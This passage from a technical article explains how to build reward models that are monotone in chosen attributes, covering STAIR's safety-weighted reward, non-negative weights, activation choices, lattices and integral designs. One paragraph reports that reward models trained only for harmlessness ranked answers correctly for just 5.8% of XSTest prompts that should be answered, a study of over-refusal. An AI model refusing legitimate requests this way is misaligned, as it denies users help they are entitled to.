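Using two inputs, minus the shortfall and minus the excess, avoids this. With a target of 50, levels of 44, 48 and 53 become (−6, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, −3). The model must still score 48 at least as high as 44, because a smaller shortfall is never worse. Neither 48 nor 53 dominates the other, so the model learns how to rank them from comparisons. The same transformation works for length when a user asks for 200 words.

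Both versions depend on the chosen ideal. If the ideal is set at 50 metres but residents actually prefer 55, the model can never score 55 above 50. A builder who knows only that the best level lies between 48 and 57 can measure shortfall below 48 and excess above 57, but the model then cannot distinguish between levels within that range. If even a rough range is unknown, the level should be left unconstrained.

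### When safety reverses the effect of helpfulness

Helpfulness seems like a safe attribute to constrain until someone asks for help with a crime. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, designed a reward for this case. Their method trains a language model to reason about the risks of a request before answering it. A search explores many lines of reasoning and rewards the final answers, using the model's own ratings of helpfulness H and safety S. Both lie between −1 and 1, and S is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues wanted the reward R to meet three requirements:

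- Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.
- More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one.
- If safety is fixed at a certain value C1, differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness. If helpfulness is fixed at a certain value C2, they equal differences in safety.

To find a formula, Zhang and colleagues assume that the effect of helpfulness depends only on safety, so ∂R/∂H = F(S) for some continuous function F. Integrating over H gives

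R(H, S) = F(S)·H + G(S),

where G is still unknown. At S = C1, two answers differ in reward by F(C1)(H₁ − H₂). The third requirement makes this equal to H₁ − H₂, so F(C1) = 1. At H = C2, the reward is C2·F(S) + G(S), and its differences must equal differences in S. It can therefore differ from S only by a constant c, which gives G(S) = S − C2·F(S) + c. Substituting this into the first formula gives

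R(H, S) = F(S)·H + S − C2·F(S) + c.

The second requirement makes F(S) positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones, so F(0) = 0. Meeting the first requirement still depends on the constants. With F(S) = S, C2 = 1 and c = 0, the formula reduces to S·H. An unhelpful answer with H = −1 would then score 0.5 if it were unsafe (S = −0.5) and −0.5 if it were safe (S = 0.5). Zhang and colleagues choose C2 = −1, which gives R = S·H + 2S = S(H + 2). Since H + 2 is always between 1 and 3, the reward has the same sign as S, and every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.

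| Answer | H | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unhelpful | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| Safe and helpful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.32 |
| Unsafe and vague | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.20 |
| Unsafe and detailed | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.32 |

The same gain in helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer by 1.12 and lowers the reward of an unsafe one by 1.12. A model that is monotone in both inputs cannot reproduce this. A detailed unsafe answer rates at least as high as a vague one on both inputs, so the model must give it at least as high a reward. This is the wrong order for instructions for making a weapon, for example.

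Partial monotonicity solves the problem if the builder constrains safety and leaves helpfulness free. The effect of safety on R is H + 2, which is always positive, so the constraint is consistent with STAIR's reward everywhere. But the model then has to learn from comparisons that helpfulness is good in safe answers, even though the builder already knew this.

Gating keeps that knowledge by using a different formula on each side of the safety line:

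- safe answers: r = 1 + sigmoid(m(H, S))
- unsafe answers: r = −1 − sigmoid(n(H, −S))

Here m and n are networks that are monotone in both inputs. Safe answers score between 1 and 2, and unsafe answers between −2 and −1. Greater helpfulness can only raise a safe answer's score and lower an unsafe answer's, and a safer answer never scores lower than a less safe one that is equally helpful. The factor β from the Bradley–Terry model can scale the gaps between scores to match the strength of people's preferences. However, the score jumps by at least 2 at S = 0, so misjudging whether a borderline answer is safe causes a large error in its score. STAIR has the same weakness in practice, because its model rates answers only as safe or unsafe.

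After three rounds of training with STAIR, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.41 to 0.88 out of 1, and its win rate against GPT-4 on general instructions rose from 26% to 39%. These gains come from the whole method, including the reasoning format and the search, so we can't tell from them how much the reward formula contributed.

The same conflict arises in language-model reward models that learn from text alone. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness data, or both. On XSTest, the models trained only for harmlessness ranked the answers correctly for 98.7% of the prompts that should be refused, but for only 5.8% of those that should be answered. Training on both kinds of data did not reliably combine the strengths of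 the specialised models. On helpfulness tests, the mixed models were correct on average in only 57% of the cases that at least one specialised model got right.

### What a wrong constraint costs

Suppose nine people in ten prefer a 100-word answer to a 300-word answer with the same content, but the builder has constrained the score never to fall as length increases. The model must score the longer answer at least as high, so it can never give the shorter one more than a 50% chance of winning. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.69 per comparison, which it reaches by scoring the two equally. An unconstrained model that predicts 90% would average 0.33. More data can correct an unconstrained model that gets this pair wrong, but it can't close the gap for the constrained model, because no weights that satisfy the constraint can score the shorter answer higher.

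According to *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), monotonicity should improve predictions only if the imposed pattern matches the truth. A mismatch can be hard to notice when the model can compensate through other inputs. For example, suppose a reward model is wrongly constrained never to lower its score as answers get longer. If longer answers in the training data also have more paragraphs, the model can penalise paragraph count, which is unconstrained, and still fit the comparisons. The error appears once a policy learns to write long answers in a single paragraph.

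Koklev's benchmark includes models with deliberately reversed signs, and a builder can use the same method to check a constraint. If reversing one attribute's sign hardly changes accuracy on held-out comparisons, the data contain little evidence about that attribute, and only prior knowledge supports the constraint. If the reversed model does better, the builder should check the encoding and look again for exceptions.

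With thousands of comparisons, a doubtful attribute should stay unconstrained, since the model can probably learn its direction from the data. With 20 comparisons the choice is harder, because the model may easily learn the wrong sign everywhere for an unconstrained attribute, while a constraint that holds in 95% of situations is wrong only in the other 5%. The constraint may therefore be the better choice if the model will score ordinary outcomes. If an optimiser will search for high scores, the 5% matter more, because the search may find exactly those situations.

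## Guaranteeing monotonicity through the signs of the weights

Once the builder has chosen which attributes to constrain and encoded each one so that more is better, the network's reward must never fall when one of them increases and the other inputs stay the same. The simplest way to guarantee this is to keep every weight at zero or above and use an activation function that never decreases. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) trace this method back to 1993 in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. It takes only a few lines of code, but with ReLU the network cannot represent many ordinary preferences, and much of the later research tries to remove this limitation.

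### Why non-negative weights are enough

Suppose a network has two hidden layers, as in the design of Wang and colleagues:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁), k = σ(W₂h + b₂), r = w₃·k + b₃.

The chain rule gives the effect of input i on the score, summed over all units j and m:

∂r/∂xᵢ = Σ w₃[m] · σ′ₘ · W₂[m, j] · σ′ⱼ · W₁[j, i].

Here σ′ⱼ and σ′ₘ are the slopes of the activation at unit j of the first hidden layer and unit m of the second. Each term corresponds to one path from the input to the score, and with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units every input has 1,000 paths. If no weight is negative and the activation never decreases, every factor is at least zero, and so is the sum. The biases don't appear in the formula and can take any value. Extra layers only add more weights and slopes as factors.

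The argument does not depend on slopes, so it holds even though ReLU has no slope at zero. Raising an input cannot lower any weighted sum in the first hidden layer, so it cannot lower any of that layer's outputs. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the score.

The condition is stricter than monotonicity requires, because two negative weights on one path multiply to a positive number. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a monotone network can contain negative weights, and one of the remedies below depends on this.

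### Keeping the weights non-negative during training

Ordinary gradient descent will push some weights below zero. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* handles this by clipping, which resets negative weights to zero or to random numbers close to zero after each training step. The alternative is to train an unconstrained number z and compute the weight w from it. Sill, in *Monotonic Networks* (1997), and Wang and colleagues use w = e^z, while Runje and Shankaranarayana use w = |z|. Another option is softplus, w = log(1 + e^z).

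The transform changes how fast each weight learns. A gradient step moves z in proportion to the slope dw/dz, and the movement in z changes w in proportion to the same slope. The step in w therefore differs from an ordinary step by a factor of about (dw/dz)²:

| Method | dw/dz | Factor at w = 0.01 | Factor at w = 1 | Factor at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | w | 0.0001 | 1 | 25 |
| Softplus | 1 − e^(−w) | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
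| Absolute value | ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping | no transform | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an exponential is used to keep weights positive, small weights almost stop changing during training and large ones change very fast, which can make training unstable. Softplus also slows small weights but updates large ones at close to the normal rate. Neither can produce a weight of exactly zero, so an irrelevant attribute always keeps a slight influence. With the absolute value, a weight that training pushes below zero becomes positive again and can bounce near zero until the step size shrinks, while clipping holds it at zero. If clipping sets all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights to zero, the weights that feed into the unit receive no gradient. Replacing negative weights with a small positive number instead of zero avoids this.

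The initial weights also need attention. Standard methods draw them symmetrically around zero, so positive and negative contributions roughly cancel. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives 100 inputs of 0.5 and has weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its weighted sum is typically within about 0.5 of zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope near 0.25. Taking the absolute values of the weights raises the average sum to about 4, where the slope is only 0.018, and each further layer shrinks the gradient again.

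Very small and very large gradients both make training difficult. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, found both in untrained networks with non-negative weights and 128 units per layer. With sigmoid activations, the average gradient was 0.0019 for four layers and 0.00099 for ten. With ReLU, which doesn't flatten out for large inputs, it was 3.54 for four layers and 3,311 for ten.

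The exponential needs its own correction because z near zero gives a weight near 1, so a unit with 100 inputs adds them up at nearly full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore draw z from a range that extends much lower, from −6 − 1/s to 1/s, where s is the number of inputs to the unit. For 100 inputs, the average weight is then about 0.17, and the weights add up to about 17 instead of 100.

### Refitting the four outcomes

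The linear score from the earlier example shows what the transforms do when the data don't determine the sign of an attribute's weight. The person preferred C = (0.8, 0.2) to B = (0.5, 0.5) and B to A = (0.2, 0.8), and unconstrained training ranked C above D = (0.8, 0.8). With the transforms, w₁ = e^(z₁) and w₂ = e^(z₂), and both weights start at 1.

As before, the loss pushes w₁ up and w₂ down with equal force. Call this force g. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, the exponential multiplies each push by the square of the weight:

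dw₁/dt = g·w₁², dw₂/dt = −g·w₂².

Dividing each equation by its squared weight shows that 1/w₁ falls at rate g while 1/w₂ rises at rate g, so 1/w₁ + 1/w₂ keeps its starting value of 2 throughout training. When w₁ reaches 2, w₂ is 2/3. The scores are then 0.93 for A, 1.33 for B, 1.73 for C and 2.13 for D, which correctly ranks D first.

Clipping follows a different path. The two weights change by equal amounts, so w₁ + w₂ = 2 until they reach (2, 0). From then on w₂ stays at zero and D ties with C. The tie satisfies the definition of monotonicity, but the model has learned to ignore the second attribute completely. The absolute value leads to the same point, apart from the bouncing. Softplus falls in between:

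| Method | w₂ when w₁ = 2 | Score of C | Score of D | w₂ when w₁ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.67 | 1.73 | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| Softplus | 0.53 | 1.71 | 2.03 | 0.12 |
| Clipping | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0 |

However long the exponential version trains, w₂ never falls below 1/2, so D always leads C by at least 0.3. This minimum comes from the starting weights, not the data, and starting at (0.1, 0.1) would lower it to 0.03. The size of an untested attribute's effect therefore depends largely on the initialisation, even though the constraint determines its direction.

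The result also depends on the optimiser. Wang and colleagues train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the steps for each parameter. In this example, Adam would move z₁ and z₂ by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions, which keeps the product w₁w₂ near 1. The second weight would be about 0.5 when the first reaches 2, and it would keep falling towards zero. D would still rank first, but its margin would shrink.

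In the unconstrained model, a penalty on large parameters favoured the wrong sign for w₂. With exponential weights, a penalty on z² instead pulls z towards zero and therefore w towards 1, which helps keep an untested attribute in the score.

### Why ReLU cannot represent diminishing returns

A function is convex if its value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. ReLU is convex and non-decreasing. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a non-decreasing convex function applied to a convex function. It follows, layer by layer, that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only produce convex scores, whatever its width or depth.

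In a convex score, each extra unit of an attribute adds at least as much as the one before. Such a score therefore cannot represent diminishing returns and can at best approximate them with a straight line.

*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of √x between 0 and 1, where the unavoidable error is 1/8. To see why, suppose a convex function stays within c of √x on this interval. It is at most c at x = 0 and at most 1 + c at x = 1, so by convexity it is at most 1/4 + c at x = 1/4. The true value there is 1/2, so c must be at least 1/8. The line x + 1/8 achieves this error, and a larger network cannot reduce it.

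For a reward model, the limit affects the order of outcomes as well as the shape of the curve. Suppose a different person prefers B, the balanced outcome, to both A and C. B lies halfway between them, so a convex model must satisfy r(B) ≤ (r(A) + r(C)) / 2, and B can never score higher than both. The average Bradley–Terry loss on these two comparisons cannot fall below 0.69, the loss from guessing. Passing the score through a sigmoid would not let B score higher than both, because a sigmoid leaves the order unchanged.

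Runje and Shankaranarayana illustrate the problem by fitting x³ between −1 and 1, where it is concave (the reverse of convex) below zero and convex above it. With non-negative weights, going from 2 to 32 ReLU units hardly improved the fit, because the network could not fit the concave half.

The limit also explains a result in the appendix of Wang and colleagues. They trained networks on 30 comparisons between outcomes whose two attributes added up to 10. The true utility had two peaks along that line, which networks with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU with a small positive slope below zero, failed to capture. Leaky ReLU is convex and increasing too, so with positive weights the score along any straight line must be convex, and a convex curve has no peak between its ends. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the shallow architecture, but extra layers would not have helped, because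 the score would still be convex.

### S-shaped activations

One solution is to use an activation with both convex and concave parts, such as the sigmoid, which is convex below zero and concave above it. A single sigmoid unit can therefore represent diminishing returns, and a sum of two can rank B above A and C.

The theory begins with the threshold activation, which outputs 0 for negative totals and 1 otherwise. A steep sigmoid approximates it. Mikulincer and Reichman cite Daniels and Velikova, who showed that threshold networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function with as many hidden layers as inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman show that three hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs.

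They also prove that one hidden layer is not always enough. No such network can give a score of 0 to (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) and a score of 1 to (1, 1), because any unit that switches on between (0, 0) and (1, 1) must also be on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on which of its weights is larger. A reward model's task is easier because only the order of the scores has to be right. One unit that switches on when the first attribute reaches 1, and another that does the same for the second attribute, give the four points scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, which ranks the balanced outcome, (1, 1), first.

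Requiring non-negative weights can also mean that a much larger network is needed. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that, for some monotone functions of d inputs, the number of units a threshold network needs grows faster than any polynomial in d if its weights must be non-negative, but only polynomially if they are unconstrained. This should matter little for a reward model with five attributes, because the result concerns growth as d becomes large.

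The flat ends of the sigmoid cause more practical trouble, because they produce the small gradients described above and also bound the score. Far outside the training data the score levels off, so an optimiser can barely distinguish a good outcome from a much better one, although the score never reverses their order. Bounded versions of ReLU behave the same way, and a later section describes their use in auctions.

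### Sill's min-max network

Sill's network replaces the usual activations with maximum and minimum operations. It computes many weighted sums of the inputs with positive weights and divides them into groups. Each group outputs its largest sum, and the network outputs the smallest of the group values:

r(x) = minimum over groups of (maximum over the sums in the group).

Raising an input with positive weights raises every sum, so it cannot lower any maximum or the final minimum. The maximum produces convex pieces and the minimum produces concave ones. Two groups with one sum each can represent min(x₁, x₂), which scores B at 0.5 and both A and C at 0.2. (Exponential weights can only approach the zeros in this formula.)

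Sill proves that such networks can come as close as desired to any continuous monotone function m on inputs between 0 and 1, provided its slopes are bounded. The proof places a grid over the inputs and builds one group for each grid point s:

1. The group contains a constant equal to m(s), and one steep plane per input that passes through the value m(s) at s.
2. At any x that s dominates or equals, the steep planes lie at or below m(s), so the group outputs m(s).
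3. If x exceeds s by a full grid step or more in some input, the steep plane for that input lifts the group above the highest value of m, and the minimum ignores the group.
4. The network's output at x therefore lies between the values of m at the grid corners just below and just above x. Since m is monotone, m(x) lies between the same two values.
5. A finer grid brings the two values as close together as desired.

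The construction shows what is possible, but it would be a poor design because it needs so many groups. With two attributes, slopes of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, it needs 21 grid points per attribute, or 441 groups. With ten attributes, it needs more than 10²⁰ groups. A trained network may need only a few, because it can place its planes where they improve the fit to the data.

The design's weak point is training, because at each input only one sum determines the output and receives a gradient. If a sum never determines the output, its weights are never updated. Sill starts every sum close to a linear model fitted to the data, so the network begins with a reasonable fit. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) reports that the original design often gets stuck in poor solutions because of these zero gradients, and replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth, strictly increasing versions.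 A common smooth maximum of a and b is log(e^a + e^b), which passes some gradient to both.

### Mixing three activations

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the ordinary layered network and change only the activations. They start from a convex activation ρ, such as ReLU, and derive two others. The first is the point reflection −ρ(−x), which is concave. For ReLU it equals min(x, 0), which rises to zero and then stays flat. The second joins shifted pieces of ρ and its reflection into a bounded curve. For ReLU, it leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips values outside that range to −1 or 1. Each layer divides its units among the three activations.

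The reflected ReLU is enough to represent the person who prefers the balanced outcome. The score

r = min(x₁ − 0.5, 0) + min(x₂ − 0.5, 0)

uses weights of 1 and gives B a score of 0 and both A and C a score of −0.3. It rewards each attribute up to 0.5 and ignores any excess.

With one hidden layer, convex and reflected units can fit x³ but not an S-shaped curve, whose slope first rises and then falls. Runje and Shankaranarayana therefore add the bounded activation. They prove that their networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range with at most as many layers as there are inputs. The proof uses only the bounded units, because they can approximate a threshold. In their experiments, though, networks made mostly of unbounded units were easier to train and more accurate. The builder must also choose in advance how to divide each layer among the types of unit, which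 adds a setting to tune.

### Alternating the flat sides

Sartor and colleagues show that the bounded activation is unnecessary if the network has enough layers. ReLU is flat on the left and its reflection is flat on the right. Applying one after the other produces a function that is flat on both sides:

ReLU(min(αx − 0.5, 0) + 1).

This function equals 0 when αx is below −0.5, 1 when αx is above 0.5, and αx + 0.5 in between. As α grows, it approaches a threshold function at x = 0.

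A network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any monotone function at any finite set of points, as long as its activations are monotone and the side on which they flatten out alternates from layer to layer. The proof sorts the points by their target values. The first hidden layer separates each point from those with higher values, and the second combines these separations into regions. For each point, the third layer has a unit that switches on only for points with an equal or higher target. The output layer adds up the increments between successive targets. For targets of 1, 4 and 6, it adds 1 for all three points, another 3 for the last two and another 2 for the last. The increments are never negative, so the output weights aren't either.

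The same result leads to a simpler design with only one activation. Suppose two successive layers have weights that are zero or negative. For a single unit with weights −a and −c,

−c · σ(−a·x + b) = c · [−σ(−(a·x − b))].

Making the weights before and after a ReLU non-positive is equivalent to keeping them non-negative and replacing ReLU(x) with its reflection, −ReLU(−x). A four-layer ReLU network with non-positive weights is thus equivalent to one with non-negative weights whose activations alternate between ReLU and its reflection, and it can approximate any monotone function. The number of layers has to be even so that the signs cancel. For example, −ReLU(5 − y) rises until y = 5 and then stays flat, a shape that a ReLU network with only non-negative weights cannot produce.

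Non-positive weights are still awkward to start. If all attributes are positive and the biases begin at zero, every total in the first layer is negative, ReLU outputs zero everywhere and no gradient flows. Sartor and colleagues avoid this with a layer that accepts weights of either sign. It splits the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and computes

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

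The second term also rises with x, because σ(−x) falls as x rises and the weights in W⁻ are negative. With ReLU, a weight of 2 contributes 2·max(x, 0) and a weight of −2 contributes 2·min(x, 0). The first rises with x when x is positive, and the second when x is negative. The sign of a weight now determines whether the unit responds to positive or negative x, and training can change the sign freely.

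This layer works with standard initialisation. In the gradient test described earlier, its average gradient was 0.010 with four layers and 1.259 with ten, a much narrower range than for non-negative weights with ReLU. Sartor and colleagues also fitted cos(x) + x, a monotone curve with several flat spots. Non-negative weights with ReLU failed, as expected from the convexity limit. Sigmoid units succeeded but learned slowly. The new layer learned fastest of the three monotone designs and, at 256 units per layer, nearly matched an unconstrained network. Because the test used one smooth curve with one input, it is better evidence about ease of training than about preference data. The theorem also requires an activation that flattens on at least one side, and Sartor and colleagues leave open whether Leaky ReLU would work.

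### Constraining only some inputs

A partially monotone network must be monotone in only some of its inputs. The first-layer weights on those constrained inputs must be non-negative, while the weights on the other inputs can have any sign. All later weights must be non-negative, because any unit after the first layer may depend on a constrained input. If the network of Wang and colleagues had three inputs and one were unconstrained, 100 of its 300 first-layer weights could have any sign, but all 1,010 later weights would still have to be non-negative.

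Runje and Shankaranarayana label each input 1 if the output should increase with it, −1 if the output should decrease with it, and 0 if it is unconstrained. The first layer makes the weights on inputs labeled 1 positive, makes those on inputs labeled −1 negative, and leaves the others unchanged. Every later layer uses 1 for all its inputs, so it makes all their weights positive.

This design restricts free inputs more than it appears to. With ReLU, the score is convex in the free inputs too, so it cannot peak at a medium answer length. It can only be highest at one end of the range. The mixed or alternating activations remove this restriction. So does a second design by Runje and Shankaranarayana, which first sends the free inputs through a network of any kind and then joins its outputs to the constrained inputs:

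r = M(constrained inputs, G(free inputs)).

Here G may use any weights and activations, but M must be monotone in the constrained inputs. In a language-model reward model, G could process the text embedding while the accuracy and cost scores go directly to M.

The guarantee depends on keeping the two routes separate. If the builder also feeds accuracy into G, accuracy can affect the score through weights whose signs are unconstrained. Some standard components can also break monotonicity, though less obviously. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's outputs from each of them, so a rise in one unit's output lowers the normalised values of the others. Batch normalisation uses fixed averages after training and preserves monotonicity if its scale factors are positive. Sartor and colleagues suggest batch normalisation as a possible fix for the initialisation problem but did not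 test it.

### Why Swish breaks the guarantee

The proof at the start of this section needs an activation that never decreases. Wang and colleagues use Swish, x·sigmoid(x), whose slope is

e^x (x + e^x + 1) / (e^x + 1)².

The slope of Swish is zero where x + e^x + 1 = 0, at about x = −1.28, and negative to the left of that point. As x rises from far below zero, Swish falls from almost 0 to −0.28 before it starts to climb. Sartor and colleagues list Swish and GELU as non-monotone and unsuitable for their method.

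Positive weights don't guarantee monotonicity with Swish. For example, a single unit with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −4 gives outcome C a total of −3 and a score of −0.14, and outcome D a total of −2.4 and a score of −0.20. The model scores C above D, although D dominates C.

Wang and colleagues state that positive weights make the model monotonically increasing. Their appendix on activation functions compares performance but does not discuss the interval where Swish decreases. They also quote Sill's theorem to support the network's flexibility, but that theorem covers min-max networks. Mikulincer and Reichman stress that such networks are very different from a layered network with a standard activation.

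In practice the violations may be rare or small. The slope of Swish never falls below about −0.1 and reaches 1.1 on the positive side, so other units can easily outweigh a few in the decreasing region. Biases also start close to zero, so the first layer's totals start above −1.28 if the attributes are not negative. Training can change the biases, though, so the network tends towards monotonicity but is not guaranteed to be monotonic.

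If every input is constrained, a builder can check a trained Swish network for monotonicity by computing the total at every hidden unit once, with each attribute set to its lowest possible value. If all the totals are at least −1.27, the network is monotone over the attributes' whole range. Raising the inputs can only raise the first layer's totals, so that layer stays in the increasing part of Swish, and the same then holds for each later layer. A network that fails this check may still be monotone, because other paths through the network can compensate.

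Replacing Swish with softplus would restore the guarantee because softplus always increases, but softplus is convex and so brings back the limit on representing diminishing returns. Swish avoids that limit because it is concave for inputs below about -2.4 and above about 2.4. The lower range lies entirely where Swish decreases, so some of its extra flexibility comes from the same decrease that breaks the guarantee. The sigmoid is strictly increasing and not convex. Wang and colleagues found that Swish performed only marginally better than the sigmoid on their six test problems, so for a small reward model of the kind they build, switching to the sigmoid would restore the guarantee with little apparent loss of performance.

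## Other ways to obtain monotonicity

Non-negative weights are one of several ways to stop a score from falling when an attribute rises. A designer can also fix the order of the values in a lookup table, integrate a positive function, or add a rising term steep enough to outweigh any fall in the rest of the network. These are all hard constraints. Soft constraints leave the network's structure unchanged and penalise violations during training, and a solver can then search for any violations that remain.

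### Calibrated lattices

A lattice is a table of scores at the points of a regular grid, with a rule for interpolating between them. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, showed how to learn the table from data while keeping the score monotone. With two attributes between 0 and 1, the smallest lattice has four entries, one for each corner of the square. If θ₁₀ is the score at (1, 0), and so on, the score at any other point is

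r(x) = θ₀₀(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + θ₁₀x₁(1 − x₂) + θ₀₁(1 − x₁)x₂ + θ₁₁x₁x₂.

The four multipliers add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the corners, with more weight on the nearer ones. Suppose the entries are θ₀₀ = 0, θ₁₀ = 0.6, θ₀₁ = 0.1 and θ₁₁ = 1. For outcome C = (0.8, 0.2), the multipliers are 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16, which gives a score of 0.55. The other scores are 0.25 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.75 for D. The lattice's scores match both of the person's choices and rank D first.

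The slope in the first attribute shows why the order of the entries is enough:

∂r/∂x₁ = (1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

This slope is a weighted average of the rise along the bottom edge of the square, here 0.6, and the rise along the top edge, here 0.9, so it is never negative if both rises are zero or more. Both rises must meet this condition, because the slope equals the bottom rise when x₂ = 0 and the top rise when x₂ = 1. Two similar inequalities cover the second attribute. Together, the four inequalities allow every monotone function that a lattice of this form can represent, whereas requiring non-negative weights excludes some monotone networks.

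Gupta and colleagues also give a training objective for comparisons, with a hinge or logistic loss on the score gap. The score is linear in the table entries, so the problem is convex and training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. However, the monotonicity constraint can't supply information that the comparisons lack. An unconstrained lattice that starts with all entries at zero and is trained only on A, B and C learns a multiple of x₁ − x₂, the same error as in the linear score. If each training step ends by moving the entries to the nearest correctly ordered values, the lattice learns a score that depends only on x₁, and D ties with C. The builder can break the tie by requiring neighbouring entries to differ by a minimum amount.

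A lattice can represent a preference for balance. With entries 0, 0, 0 and 1, the score is x₁x₂, which gives B 0.25 and both A and C 0.16. But a lattice with two grid points per attribute can't represent diminishing returns in a single attribute, because the score is linear in each attribute when the others are fixed. Calibrators solve this by transforming each attribute with a piecewise-linear curve before it enters the lattice. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) points out that such a curve is itself a one-dimensional lattice. For an electric car's range, the curve might map 0 km to 0, 200 km to 0.7 and 500 km to 1, so that each extra kilometre counts less beyond 200. The calibrators are learned together with the table, which makes the training problem non-convex.

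The size of the table limits the method. With k attributes, the table has 2^k entries and k·2^(k−1) ordering constraints. Five attributes need 32 entries and 80 constraints, but 20 need over a million entries and ten million constraints. Gupta and colleagues' case studies use up to 16 attributes. Computing a score takes little time even with a large table, because a faster interpolation scheme uses only k + 1 entries at a time. Gupta and colleagues report 2 microseconds for 20 attributes.

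Deep lattice networks combine many small lattices with calibrators and linear layers instead of using one huge table. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) describes how each layer takes the previous layer's monotone outputs as monotone inputs, which keeps the whole network monotone. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) argues that lattices are still computationally demanding with many inputs and can produce step-like relationships. A lattice also covers only a bounded range, so if the builder clips attributes to that range, the score is flat beyond it.

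### Integrating a positive function

A function with a positive slope everywhere must increase. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore train a network to output the slope and integrate it to get the function:

r(x, u) = ∫₀ˣ f(t, u) dt + β(u).

Here x is the constrained attribute, u holds the free inputs, and f and β are ordinary networks with weights of any sign. The only restriction is that f's output must be positive. Wehenkel and Louppe ensure this by passing its final weighted sum z through a function that equals e^z for negative z and z + 1 otherwise. The slope of r in x is exactly f(x, u).

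Diminishing returns are easy to represent, because f only has to fall as t rises. For example, the utility (1 − e^(−0.35y)) / 0.35 from Wang and colleagues' test problem is the integral of e^(−0.35t) from 0 to y. The idea of integrating a positive function is older than neural networks of this kind. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2009 spline method by Shively and colleagues that integrates an exponential.

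A computer has to approximate the integral by evaluating f at several points between 0 and x, so each score requires many passes through the inner network. Wehenkel and Louppe use Clenshaw–Curtis quadrature, which converges quickly when f is smooth but needs more points when f changes fast. Memory use doesn't grow with the number of points, because the gradient of the integral is also an integral, which the program can sum point by point without storing every pass.

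The approximation can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose f(t) = e^(−t) and the program evaluates it only at the midpoint. The approximate score is x·e^(−x/2), which falls from 0.74 at x = 2 to 0.54 at x = 4, although the true integral rises from 0.86 to 0.98. Wehenkel and Louppe's rule is much more accurate, but a builder should still check that adding more points barely changes the scores.

The formula covers only one constrained attribute, which is a greater limitation for reward models. Wehenkel and Louppe designed it for invertible transformations in probability models, where one is enough. With two constrained attributes, such as accuracy and clarity, the builder can add two integrals, F₁(x₁, u) + F₂(x₂, u). The second attribute must not enter F₁ as a free input, because raising it could then lower F₁ by more than it raises F₂. The sum therefore can't make accuracy count for more when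 clarity is high. To allow such interactions, the builder can feed the integrals into a network with non-negative weights, but must then choose an activation, as in the previous section. The integral form suits recalibrating a single score according to context, and *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) uses it for this purpose in industrial ranking.

### Adding a term that outweighs any fall

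If a network's output can fall by at most λ when an attribute rises by 1, adding λ times the attribute cancels any fall. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams proposed this design in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) and developed it further in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*. The score is

r(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the constrained attributes),

where g is a network whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ. Mathematicians call such a limit on a function's rate of change a Lipschitz bound.

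The bound on g comes from the weights. Suppose g has L layers, and training rescales the weights so that the absolute values of those leaving any one input or unit add up to at most λ^(1/L). The slope limit then follows in four steps:

1. Raise input i by a small amount δ. The first layer's totals change by at most λ^(1/L)·δ altogether, adding up the absolute changes.
2. An activation whose slope is never above 1 cannot enlarge these changes.
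3. Every later layer multiplies the overall change by at most λ^(1/L) again.
4. After L layers, g has changed by at most λδ, so −λ ≤ ∂g/∂xᵢ ≤ λ.

For a constrained attribute, the added term contributes λ to the slope, so 0 ≤ ∂r/∂xᵢ ≤ 2λ. With three layers and λ = 8, for example, the weights leaving each unit can add up to at most 2, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The free inputs receive no added term, so their slopes can have either sign.

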